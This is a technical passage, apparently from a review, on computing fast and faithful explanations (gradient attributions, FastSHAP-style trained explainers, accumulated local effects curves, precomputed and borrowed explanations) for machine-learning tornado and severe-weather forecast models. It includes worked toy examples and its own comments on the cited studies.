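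A later benchmark in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses images of circles and squares in which one shape raises the probability of a class and the other lowers it, so it can reveal methods that get the sign of an effect wrong. Sign errors are a particular concern with layer-wise relevance propagation, which also takes one backward pass but divides up the forecast itself at each layer instead of computing slopes. One popular rule passes back only positive contributions, so a forecaster using it would never see that a high cloud base had lowered a tornado probability.

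Higgs and colleagues derived their reference explanations from the Lorenz equations, which contain interactions. They built separate references for slopes, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Except for the positive-only rule, the methods' magnitudes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one.

The network's explanations were furthest from the physical references in the calm parts of the system, where its forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning the right relationships. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations will make physical sense.

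An explanation that looks wrong may be faithful to a flawed model. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues in which GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact but overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold compared with a physical model, because the network had learned unrealistic physics. Baño-Medina and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2025 that the strengthening of the storm Xynthia depended on the same narrow band of moisture in both another AI model and a physical model. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) extends such comparisons to every step of a multi-step forecast.

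### Filtering a tornado network's maps

Gradient maps can be very noisy even for a single-step forecast. In *Significance-tested and physically constrained interpretation of a deep-learning model for tornadoes*, Lagerquist (2020) developed a way to filter out this noise for a network that uses radar images and a profile of the surrounding air to estimate the probability of a tornado within an hour.

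Lagerquist averaged the plain-gradient maps of the 100 tornadic storms with the highest forecast probabilities. The average map showed the tornado probability increasing with low-level rotation and with reflectivity in the storm's core, as a meteorologist would expect. Lagerquist compared it with maps from three sources that should contain little information about tornadoes: an untrained edge detector, the same network with one layer randomized, and a network trained on randomized labels. A statistical test, corrected for testing many points at once, identified the points where the real map differed from these by more than chance would explain.

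Only 16–23% of the points passed, and 20–22% passed for the 100 tornadic storms with the lowest probabilities. A display could hide the rest, but some of the hidden points might matter. For example, an edge detector and a well-trained network may both highlight the edge of a storm, and that edge may be relevant to the forecast. The test also used averages over 100 storms, so a forecaster can't use it to decide which points to trust on the map of a single storm.

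Class-activation maps, which show which parts of the image counted as evidence for a tornado, did much better, with 65–81% of points passing. But they give only one value per location for all the radar variables combined, so a forecaster couldn't tell whether the evidence was rotation or reflectivity. The values are also never negative, so the maps couldn't show what had lowered the probability.

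Correcting for multiple tests matters on large maps. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) tests gradient-times-input maps at each of 30,600 grid points to find the regions that consistently influence forecasts of a North Atlantic pressure pattern. Without a correction, about 1,500 of those points could pass by chance at the usual 5% level.

### Faster explanations for tabular data

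Many storm models read a short table of measurements instead of a map. For neural networks of this kind, Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a way to reduce the noise in gradient times input without extra passes for each case. Before deployment, the program computes the gradient $g$ for every training case and averages the products of its entries into a matrix, $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum g g^\top$. It keeps only the strongest patterns in this matrix, giving $M_K$. To explain a new case, it computes one gradient and filters it through the matrix:

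$$e_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,(g M_K)_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the input's average. Slopes that follow a common pattern in the training data get larger, and unusual ones shrink.

Katakam tested it on three artificial problems with 20 inputs each, of which only five or six mattered:

| Method | Rank correlation, linear problem | Rank correlation, nonlinear problem | Rank correlation, problem with interactions | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
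|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 |

At 33 milliseconds each, a million SHAP explanations would take about nine hours, while AGOP-IxG would need less than two minutes. That difference could determine which method a bank chooses if it explains every credit decision. A warning office tracking 30 storms would wait only about a second for SHAP at the same rate, so fidelity matters more there than speed.

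The fidelity results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. For the two harder problems, Katakam calculated the "true" attributions by applying gradient times input to the formula that generated the data. This favours methods of the same type over SHAP, which estimates a different quantity. The scores also ignore signs, so they don't measure whether AGOP-IxG would correctly show a forecaster that a high cloud base had lowered the probability. Because the matrix rescales the gradient, the attributions also don't add up to the change in the forecast.

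AGOP-IxG gave the least credit to irrelevant inputs, 24% on the nonlinear problem compared with 41% for SHAP. But the networks had fitted their training data perfectly, including its random errors, and may have used the irrelevant inputs to do so. If so, an explanation that gave those inputs some credit would be more faithful to the network. Katakam also removed the top-ranked inputs from two real data sets and retrained the network, and the five methods performed about equally well on this test.

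The filter could also hide what is unusual about a storm. Suppose rotation has a slope of 1 in every training storm, while cloud base has a slope of 1 in a tenth of them and 0 in the rest. In a storm where both slopes are 1, the filter changes them to 1.1 for rotation and 0.2 for cloud base. If both inputs are equally far from their averages, cloud base gets less than a fifth as much credit as rotation, although the network is equally sensitive to both.

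## Training a second model to predict the explanation

AGOP-IxG saves time by doing part of its work before deployment, and a trained explainer does nearly all of its work then. The explainer is a second model, usually a neural network, that outputs attributions in a single pass. Training it can take hours, but each explanation then often takes just a few milliseconds. Researchers call these methods "amortized" because the training time is spread over all the explanations that follow.

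### Two ways to train an explainer

In one design, developers run a slow method on thousands of past storms, save the attributions as references, and train the explainer to reproduce them. Making the references can take a long time. In the earlier sampling example, 200 random orders took 6.2 seconds per storm, so references for 10,000 storms would take about 17 hours.

Rougher references can be enough to train the explainer. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) trained explainers on attributions from only 12 random orders per case. These references are noisy, but their errors are random and partly cancel when the network fits many similar cases at once. In the storm example, 12 orders would cut the 17 hours to about one.

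The other design needs no stored attributions, because it trains on the Shapley regression itself. KernelSHAP solves that regression again for every case. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, trained one network to solve it for all cases, by repeating these steps:

1. Pick a past storm and a random subset $S$ of its inputs, favouring very small and very large subsets as KernelSHAP does.
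2. Find $v(S)$, the forecast model's average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.
3. Run the explainer on the storm and add up its attributions for the inputs in $S$.
4. Compare this sum with how far revealing $S$ moved the output from its starting average, and adjust the explainer to shrink the squared gap.

Over many storms $x$ and subsets, this minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

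where $\theta$ stands for the explainer's adjustable weights. (For a model that predicts several classes, the loss also averages over the classes.) In their tests on tabular data, Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 subsets for each case, in pairs that reveal opposite inputs.

In the toy tornado model, the starting average is 0.2, and revealing either strong shear or a low cloud base raises it by 0.2. Suppose the explainer gives shear 0.5 and the cloud base 0.1. The squared gaps for the two single-input subsets are 0.09 and 0.01, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.05. The correct attributions, 0.3 each, reduce the loss to 0.01, the lowest possible for any pair that adds up to 0.6. The loss stays above zero even for a perfect explanation because the two inputs interact. Developers therefore can't judge fidelity from the training loss, and still need slowly computed reference explanations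 for some storms held out of training.

The explainer's raw attributions may not add up to the right total, so FastSHAP divides the shortfall equally among the $n$ inputs:

$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{corrected}}=\hat\phi_i+\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

If the explainer gave shear 0.35 and the cloud base 0.15, the total would be 0.1 too low, and the correction would change them to 0.40 and 0.20. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true Shapley values. It can still make an individual attribution less accurate, as it does here for shear.

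The FastSHAP paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the explainer with the lowest loss outputs exact Shapley values. Those values depend on how the developers hide inputs. By default, FastSHAP uses a helper network, trained beforehand to predict the forecast model's output from partial inputs. One run of the helper replaces an average over many past storms, which makes training faster. But the helper approximates the conditional definition of Shapley values, which can give credit to an input that the forecast model ignores.

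### How fast and how accurate FastSHAP is

FastSHAP took about 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 photographs from either of two image collections, after training for 11.6 hours on the first and 2.4 hours on the second. KernelSHAP took 7.6 and 18 hours, respectively, to explain the same number. Integrated gradients needed no training and took just under a minute per 1,000 photographs, so for neural networks FastSHAP's speed-up is much larger over sampling methods than over gradient methods.

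Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for the photographs, but Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with near-exact values on three tabular data sets with 12 to 96 inputs. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500 model runs to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and KernelSHAP without pairing needed 1,200 to 2,000. FastSHAP therefore saves a lot of time if each run takes a second. If a run takes a millisecond, 500 runs take only half a second, and sampling can continue until it is more accurate than FastSHAP.

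Developers also can't infer fidelity from the size of the speed-up. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) presents a system that checks instant bank payments for money laundering, and tests it on simulated payments. The system had to score and explain each suspicious payment within 200 milliseconds. The slow explainer repeatedly removed related payments to see which had affected the score, and took a median of 575.6 milliseconds. An explainer trained to imitate it took 2.38 milliseconds, 241 times faster.

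Over 57 cases, the two explainers' top-five lists had an overlap score of 0.904 but a rank correlation of −0.038. Abolfadl points out that neither figure is very informative, because the median case had only one related payment to choose from. With one candidate, the lists had to match, and the software recorded the rank correlation as zero although it is undefined for a single item. A useful test would report fidelity separately for cases with many candidate payments.

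### Imitation or regression?

Alkhatib and Boström compared the two designs on ten data sets in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*. Their explainer, FF-SHAP, imitates KernelSHAP values that were computed until they stopped changing. Its rankings matched those values better than FastSHAP's did on all ten data sets. The rank correlation was 0.72 for FF-SHAP and 0.20 for FastSHAP on one data set, but 0.86 and 0.83 on another. With 15% of the training data, FF-SHAP did about as well as FastSHAP did with all of it.

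The stored references explain only part of the improvement. FF-SHAP also receives the model's prediction as an extra input, and it trains with cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the attributions and ignores their overall size. When Alkhatib and Boström trained it with squared error instead, the 0.72 fell to 0.21, almost back to FastSHAP's level. However, cosine similarity gives a perfect score even when every attribution is double its correct size, so forecasters who display attributions in percentage points would need another step to correct the sizes.

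The test models were boosted trees, which suit an experiment because reference values are relatively easy to get. An office that uses boosted trees would do better with TreeSHAP, which is exact and already fast.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests both designs on neural networks that classify signals such as heartbeats. Its slow method divides a signal into regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and hides a region by replacing it with a realistic generated one. It then estimates Owen values, a form of the Shapley value for inputs that belong to groups. GRAIL-FAST refers to two trained explainers, one that imitates the slow method's attributions and one trained with FastSHAP's objective.

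The table compares the slow method with the version trained to imitate it. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the importance assigned to each region and the change in the forecasting model's output when a realistic replacement hides that region.

| Signals | Slow method, faithfulness | Imitating version, faithfulness | Slow method, seconds | Imitating version, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
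| Heartbeats | 0.83 | 0.78 | 12.55 | 0.035 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.66 | 0.53 | 8.61 | 0.033 |
| Synthetic | 0.87 | 0.56 | 4.53 | 0.014 |
| Synthetic with extra data | 0.92 | 0.69 | 2.72 | 0.009 |

These median times make the imitating version about 260 to 360 times faster, although the paper's text gives 290 to 710. It lost little faithfulness on the main heartbeat data and much more on the synthetic signals. (The gap in the second row could be chance, since that test had only 20 cases.)

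The imitating version was also poor at identifying the single most important point in a signal. On the synthetic signals with extra data, its highest attribution fell in the right region 10% of the time, compared with 60% for the slow method. This kind of error would especially affect a forecaster who reads only the top item in a list.

The version with FastSHAP's objective took only 3 to 6 milliseconds but was less faithful, scoring 0.56 and 0.38 on the two heartbeat sets. In a separate test on the synthetic signals it scored −0.18 and 0.00, so its rankings were no better than random. Menadjiev and colleagues suspected that the training had hidden regions differently from the test, so they retrained the explainer with the test's method, but the scores barely changed. They concluded that the network's response to a replaced region was close to noise in these signals, which left little for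 an explainer to learn.

This comparison favours imitation, but the two versions also had different architectures. The imitating version first runs the classifier with parts of the signal hidden and uses the results as an extra input, so it gets fresh evidence about each case that a pure one-pass explainer does not. It also needed 400 to 1,000 slow explanations for training, which would take up to about three and a half hours to compute at the speeds in the table.

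### Successors that change the target

Several recent explainers keep FastSHAP's objective and apply it to new kinds of model. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to weather forecasting. It explains neural networks that predict how a physical quantity, such as temperature or airflow, will change across a region. An ordinary FastSHAP explainer works on only one fixed grid. Stiller and colleagues instead train theirs to output a density of importance over space, which can be summed over the cells of any grid. On a heat-flow problem, the same explainer gave results comparable to those of a sampling method on both 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 grids, without retraining.

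In its basic form, OperatorSHAP hides all the variables at a location together. A map explaining a weather forecast this way would show which locations mattered, but not whether the moisture or the wind there mattered. Developers can treat the variables separately, but this makes the problem larger.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies FastSHAP to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because an accurate sampled explanation can take thousands of runs of a very large model.

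Other explainers learn to predict something other than the Shapley value. In *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, Pan, Moniz and Chawla train an explainer called FEX with reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good choices. FEX gives each input a probability of being kept. During training, the program draws sets of inputs from these probabilities and gives a higher reward when a small set produces a high model output. Pan and colleagues report that FEX cuts explanation time by more than 97% compared with conventional methods that need no knowledge of the model's structure.

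*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains an explainer to imitate several explanation methods. For each case, it collects explanations from different methods, removes near-duplicates, and keeps those that do well on ten measures of faithfulness. The explainer learns from these explanations and from a test of how well its own attributions predict the effect of removing inputs. The paper's proof that one explanation can be best on all ten measures assumes that some explanation predicts the effect of removal as well as possible for every choice of inputs. Shanklin and colleagues found reversals between common measures, which is a reason to check this assumption for each model.

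FEX and DeepFaith both output values between 0 and 1, so neither can show that an input lowered a prediction.

### Errors that repeat

A trained explainer normally gives the same answer every time, unlike a sampling method. If it wrongly shows a high cloud base raising a tornado probability, it will repeat the mistake whenever anyone asks about that storm, with no error interval to suggest doubt.

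Waiting longer doesn't reduce the network's error either. If the network is trained to predict the Shapley value, its error is a form of estimation error, but developers can reduce it only by retraining with more data or a better network. The error therefore stays fixed during a warning shift, as does the error from a substituted target.

Checking that the attributions add up to the required total doesn't show whether they are faithful, because the correction forces them to add up. Both versions of GRAIL-FAST matched the total almost perfectly on every data set, including the synthetic signals on which one of them ranked the regions no better than chance. Attributions that stay steady when the signal changes slightly can also be unfaithful. On the main heartbeat data, the FastSHAP version's attributions changed only about half as much as the slow method's, but they were much less faithful.

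Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show a restaurant review that a language model judged negative, where their trained explainer missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". A forecaster would find it harder to notice that an explainer had attributed the effect of a low cloud base to wind shear, since both are plausible.

Errors may also be largest for the rare storms that matter most, because the training loss is an average and common cases dominate it. Suppose one storm in 1,000 is tornadic, and the explainer's root-mean-square error is 1 percentage point for ordinary storms and 10 points for tornadic ones. The error over all storms is only 1.05 points, so a developer who looked only at this figure would miss the problem. I inferred this from how the loss works, not from measurements, but developers can easily test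 it by reporting fidelity separately for tornadic storms.

If the errors are larger, developers can sample those storms more often when they train the explainer. This gives the storms more weight in training, and it doesn't change the correct attributions as long as the definition of a hidden input stays the same. It can't make up for a kind of storm that is missing from the training data.

### Falling back and refining

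A program can keep the fast explanation for most storms and use a slower method when the fast one is likely to be wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose two ways to identify those cases. One is to train several explainers from different random starting points and measure how much their attributions disagree. The other is to train another network to predict the explainer's error, using sampled explanations as the reference.

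The developers then choose the share of cases that should receive the fast explanation unchanged. For the rest, the program also runs a sampling method and blends the two results:

$$\hat\phi=\lambda\,\hat\phi_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how uncertain the trained explanation is, and the developers set it using held-out cases. Blending the two explanations can be more accurate than using either alone, because sampling noise and the trained explainer's errors have different causes and partly cancel.

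Explainers trained on the same storms may make the same mistakes, so low disagreement does not guarantee a good explanation. The workload can also rise when time is shortest. If the program normally sends 10% of storms to the sampling method, then with 30 storms on the screen and 6.2 seconds per sampled explanation, the extra work takes about 19 seconds. An unusual outbreak that raised the share to half would increase this to about a minute and a half. The program should therefore sample the highest-priority storms first and label the other doubtful explanations as unchecked.

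*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trained an explainer for image classifiers directly on two tests, deleting an image's most important regions and adding them to a blank image. When a user asks for an explanation, the program can refine the explainer with a few more training steps on that image. Three steps raised the average score on the second test from 0.611 to 0.649 and the time per image from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds.

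The gain is hard to interpret because refinement optimises the same tests that measure it, and Zhang and McMillan's results show how misleading such scores can be. Schinagl and colleagues also checked the unrefined explainer on other measures. It ranked first on a measure that guards against clues from the shape of the deleted area, and second, behind a much slower method, on one that also accounts for the sizes of the attributions.

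### When the forecast model changes

An explainer learns to explain one version of the forecast model. If developers update the forecast model but don't retrain the explainer, the display will show explanations of the old version that look just as precise as before.

Schinagl and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately changing a classifier. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses, and the retrained classifier came to rely on the circle. The old explainer, trained before the change, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Over up to five refinement steps using the new classifier, the explanation gradually moved to the circle. A storm model could pick up a similar shortcut, such as a radar artefact that coincided with past tornadoes, and an outdated explainer would still attribute its forecasts to plausible meteorological features.

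Developers should therefore retrain and retest the explainer with every new version of the forecast model. The software should compare version numbers and withhold the explanation if they don't match. Developers should also retest the explainer when the input data changes, such as when radar scans are processed in a new way, even if the forecast model stays the same.

Retraining the explainer takes little time overall if the forecast model changes once a year, but the time adds up if the model changes every day. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) combines FastSHAP's explainer and its helper network into one to shorten training. Training took 25–61% less time than FastSHAP's on eight of ten tabular data sets, but about 50% longer on the two smallest. LightningSHAP's average error was lower on all ten. In a simulation of an attack detector that needed retraining every day, LightningSHAP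 cut the total time for training and explaining by up to 70% compared with FastSHAP.

Sampling was still much more accurate in these tests. On census data with 12 inputs, permutation sampling had an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.048 for LightningSHAP and 0.087 for FastSHAP. Sampling took about 15 milliseconds per case, so 30 cases would take less than half a second. For a small, fast model like this one, a warning office would gain almost nothing from a trained explainer.

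### How many explanations repay the training

A trained explainer saves computing time overall only after enough use. If preparation takes $T$ seconds, a slow explanation $t_{\text{slow}}$ and a fast one $t_{\text{fast}}$, the break-even number of explanations is

$$N^{*}=\frac{T}{t_{\text{slow}}-t_{\text{fast}}}$$

Here $T$ should include everything done in advance, such as making stored references and training a helper network. The count restarts each time the developers retrain.

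Schinagl and colleagues trained their explainer for about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds. They reported the first three break-even figures in the table, and the last two follow from the formula and their timings.

| Method replaced | Seconds per explanation | Explanations to break even |
|---|---|---|
| MDA, which optimises each image separately | 13.645 | 1,190 |
| TIS, which removes parts of the image | 1.167 | 14,070 |
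| ViT-CX, which also tests parts of the image | 0.860 | 19,190 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | about 69,000 |
| LeGrad, a faster gradient method | 0.006 | never |

Using fewer test steps in training cut the training time to two hours and more than halved the break-even numbers, with a small loss of quality. Using three refinement steps per image raised the break-even point against ViT-CX to about 52,000. These figures are based on elapsed time, although training used four graphics processors and explaining used one. Counting processor-hours would make the break-even numbers roughly four times as high.

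An office that explained 30 storms at every two-minute refresh would produce 900 explanations an hour. At the timings for ViT-CX, the explainer would save as much computing time as its training used after about 21 hours of severe weather, and a national system would reach that point much sooner. But forecasters also need each explanation quickly. If the alternative took 14 seconds per storm during an outbreak, an office might reasonably train an explainer even if it never saved that much computing time.

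None of these studies reports a test with operational forecasters. Stiller and colleagues mention weather warnings as a possible use, but they tested their explainer on simulated physics problems. Menadjiev and colleagues plan a user study to test whether experts find their explanations useful.

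## Explanations computed before the forecaster asks

A trained explainer still has to run when a forecaster asks about a storm. A program can avoid even that short wait by preparing material in advance and looking it up. What the forecaster learns then depends on what the developers chose to store:

| Stored in advance | What the forecaster sees | Does it explain the current prediction? |
|---|---|---|
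| Attributions for every current storm | Why this storm got this probability | Yes, until the data or the model changes |
| Rankings and effect curves | How an input affects the output on average | No |
| Statistics for typical weather patterns | How well the model forecasts on similar days | No |
| Past cases and their explanations | What happened, or what mattered, in a similar storm | No |

### Explaining every storm with its forecast

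The program can explain each storm's probabilities as soon as it has computed them, whether or not a forecaster will look at the explanation. Explaining in advance loses no more fidelity than the explanation method itself does, provided that the data and the model have not changed by the time the forecaster reads the explanation.

The explanations have to be ready before the next refresh, within two minutes for ProbSevere. At the 0.3 milliseconds per case that Tolay measured for a boosted-tree model, 1,000 storms would take about 0.3 seconds. The earlier sampling example needed just over three minutes for 30 storms, so one processor would fall further behind at every refresh, but two could keep up.

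Storage is rarely an obstacle to precomputing explanations. The data set for *Can ingredients based forecasting be learned?*, which covers Mazurek's tree interpreter study, holds two years of contributions to the two-day tornado forecasts in 3.45 gigabytes, or about 5 megabytes per day.

Developers can also judge in advance how far to trust each explanation. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) describes a system that computes exact Shapley values for three drivers of each forecast flood peak and attaches a grade, such as "supported", "shown wrong" or "not checkable". The grades come from tests on simulated data, which check whether the model responds to a driver in the right direction and by about the right amount. A real flood happens only once, so nobody can check the explanation of its peak directly. The system therefore marks that explanation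 "not checkable" locally and gives it the grade that the same type of model received in simulation.

### Effect curves

An effect curve shows how a model's output changes, on average, as one input varies. Developers compute it once for each version of the model. The forecaster finds the current storm's value of that input on the horizontal axis and reads the average effect off the vertical axis.

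The older kind of curve is partial dependence. To find its height at a cloud base of 1,500 metres, the program sets the cloud base to 1,500 metres in all $n$ past storms, leaves their other inputs alone, runs the model on each and averages the outputs:

$$\text{PD}_j(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,\,x_{i,\setminus j})$$

Here $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for all the inputs of past storm $i$ except input $j$. As with sampling, some of these altered storms are impossible.

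In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) fitted a decision tree to data with two inputs that almost always rose and fell together. The tree fitted the data well, but partial dependence gave a badly distorted curve for each input because it averaged in the tree's predictions for combinations that never occurred in the data.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes each past storm only slightly:

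1. Divide the input's range into intervals, each containing about the same number of past storms.
2. For each storm in an interval, run the model with the input moved to the top of the interval and again with it moved to the bottom.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value of interest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the past storms is zero.

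In symbols,

$$\text{ALE}_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\bigl[f(z_k,\,x_{i,\setminus j})-f(z_{k-1},\,x_{i,\setminus j})\bigr]-c$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of storms in it, $k(x)$ is the interval containing $x$, and $c$ is the shift in the last step. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, still recommends ALE over partial dependence when inputs are correlated.

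ALE also needs less computation, because it runs the model only twice per past storm for each input, regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence needs one run per storm for every point on the curve, which is 25 times as many for a curve with 50 points. With 22 inputs, 50,000 past storms and a millisecond per run, ALE would take about 37 minutes and partial dependence about 15 hours.

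An ALE curve can give forecasters a rule of thumb. Flora, Potvin and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* (2024), computed these curves for the random forest that predicts freezing roads. The predicted probability rises sharply once the road surface has been below 0°C for about 12.5 hours, then levels off. If a road has been below 0°C for 14 hours, the forecaster can see from the curve, but not from a single attribution, that another hour will hardly change the output.

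Curves can also reveal a weakness that forecasters should know about before a shift. In the tutorial's severe-wind model, downdraft speed has little importance, although strong downdrafts are a main cause of severe wind. Flora and colleagues suspect that storms on the Great Plains, where strong downdrafts are more common, often go unreported. They suggest telling forecasters that a strong downdraft does not necessarily raise the model's probability.

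### What the average leaves out

An effect curve can be accurate on average and still be wrong for the storm on the screen. In the toy tornado model, where the output is 0.8 only with strong shear and a low cloud base, the curve gives a low cloud base +0.2 and a high one −0.2. The Shapley values also depend on the shear:

| Storm | Forecast | Cloud base, from the curve | Cloud base, Shapley value |
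|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shear, low cloud base | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Weak shear, low cloud base | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Strong shear, high cloud base | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Weak shear, high cloud base | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The curve has the right sign here, but stronger interactions can hide an effect completely. Apley considers a model that multiplies two inputs, each with an average of zero. If the inputs are independent, both curves are flat, even though the two inputs together determine the output.

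A program can detect this problem by adding the curve values to the average output and comparing the sum with the forecast. For strong shear and a low cloud base, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, but the forecast is 0.8. For weak shear and a high cloud base, the sum is −0.2, which is impossible for a probability. A display could show the curves only when the sum is close to the forecast.

Plotting the attributions of individual past cases around the curve, as Flora and colleagues do, also helps. If the points near the current value are widely scattered, the input's effect depends on other inputs and the average is a poor guide. Mazurek made similar plots of tree interpreter contributions for the Colorado State forecasts. Instability above about 1,500 joules per kilogram generally raised the hail and wind probabilities, but many cases with much higher values had contributions near zero. Mazurek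 suggests that the forests had learned that instability is not enough without shear or forecast rain. A forecaster who read only the average would overestimate the role of instability in those cases.

Rankings have the same limitation, and they can also measure different things. In the road model, the time of year tied for first when Flora and colleagues ranked inputs by how much they changed the output, but it scored less than half as much as the top input when they measured how much each input improved the forecasts. A stored ranking should therefore be labeled with the measure used.

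### Skill by weather pattern

Developers can make stored information more specific by grouping past days with similar weather. Mazurek did this with a self-organising map, a small grid of nodes that each hold one typical weather map. The nodes start with random values. For each past day, the program finds the closest node and adjusts it to match that day's weather more closely, then adjusts the neighbouring nodes by a smaller amount. After many rounds, each day belongs to its closest node, and neighbouring nodes tend to represent similar weather.

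Mazurek used a three-by-three grid and described each day by its instability and low-level wind shear, both relative to normal for the time of year. After dropping days when the model forecast little severe weather, 381 days remained in the nine patterns. Mazurek then scored the two-day forecasts with the Brier skill score:

$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{\text{BS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{climatology}}}$$

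BS is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive score means that the forecast beat the long-term frequency of severe weather. Mazurek compared the patterns within the best and worst quarters of all the forecasts for each hazard:

| Pattern | Days | Typical weather | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | Unusual instability, moisture and low-level shear in the Southeast | Lowest average score among the worst wind forecasts |
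| 3 | 34 | Little large-scale forcing | Highest among the best hail forecasts and lowest among the worst |
| 5 | 16 | A trough over the eastern US | Highest among the best wind forecasts |
| 6 | 76 | A trough in the West, with warm, moist, unstable air to its east | Highest among the best tornado forecasts |
| 7 | 30 | A western trough, with strong shear only near the ground | Lowest among the worst tornado forecasts |

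These results show how reliable the model is but don't explain why it gave a particular forecast. A forecaster who recognises pattern 7 might treat a tornado probability with more caution, but would not learn whether shear or instability had produced it. Pattern 3 gives little guidance even on reliability, since it includes both the best and the worst hail forecasts. Some groups are also tiny, with only four of the 16 days in pattern 5 among the best wind forecasts.

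Live use would add another source of error. Mazurek sorted the days using reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses observations. A forecaster working two days ahead would have to choose the pattern based on forecast weather, and might choose the wrong one.

Developers could store average attributions for each pattern, but these can mislead too. Suppose one pattern in the toy model contains all the days with strong shear. Cloud base has an attribution of +0.3 on half of them and −0.3 on the other half, so its average is zero. The stored explanation would show no effect from cloud base, even though it decides the forecast on those days.

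### Borrowing from a similar case

Forecasters have long compared current weather with similar past events. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) automates this for floods. It scores past floods by their similarity in total rainfall, rainfall duration, heaviest short burst, prior ground wetness, event type and initial river flow. It keeps the five most similar, or more if there is a tie, and estimates a plausible range for the peak flow from them, which a person then reviews. These past floods are evidence about what the river might do, but they don't explain the output of a separate machine-learning model.

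A program can also store the explanation of each past case and show it for a new one. The danger is that two similar cases can have opposite explanations. Suppose the toy model counts a cloud base below 1,000 metres as low:

| | Stored storm | New storm |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | Strong | Strong |
| Cloud base | 990 m | 1,010 m |
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attribution to shear | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Attribution to cloud base | +0.3 | −0.3 |

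The storms differ by only 20 metres in one input. If the program reused the stored explanation, the forecaster would see the cloud base shown as raising the probability, when the cloud base had actually reduced it to zero.

Requiring the two forecasts to match would prevent this error but not all such errors. Suppose the threshold for strong shear is 20 metres per second. The first storm has shear of 20.5 and a cloud base at 1,010 metres, and the second has shear of 19.5 and a cloud base at 990 metres. Both get a forecast of 0, but the attributions are +0.1 for shear and −0.3 for cloud base in the first storm, and −0.3 for shear and +0.1 for cloud base in the second.

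### When similar inputs guarantee similar explanations

Borrowing is safe if the model's output changes only gradually. Let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between two cases. The model is smooth enough, or locally Lipschitz, if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

for all cases within some radius of each other. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that each Shapley value then obeys a similar limit:

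$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|\le 2L\,d(x,x')$$

The factor of 2 is there because a Shapley value averages differences between two model outputs, and both outputs can change. The smoothness must also hold for the altered cases the program creates by hiding inputs.

Suppose a model's probability can change by at most 2 percentage points per unit of distance, and two storms are half a unit apart. Each attribution can then differ by at most 2 points between them. If cloud base contributed +8 points for the stored storm, it must contribute at least +6 for the new one. A stored value of +1 could be −1 for the new storm, so the program shouldn't show its sign. An attribution has the same sign for both storms if the distance between them is less than $|\phi_i|/(2L)$, where $\phi_i$ is the stored attribution and $L$ is the most the probability can change per unit of distance.

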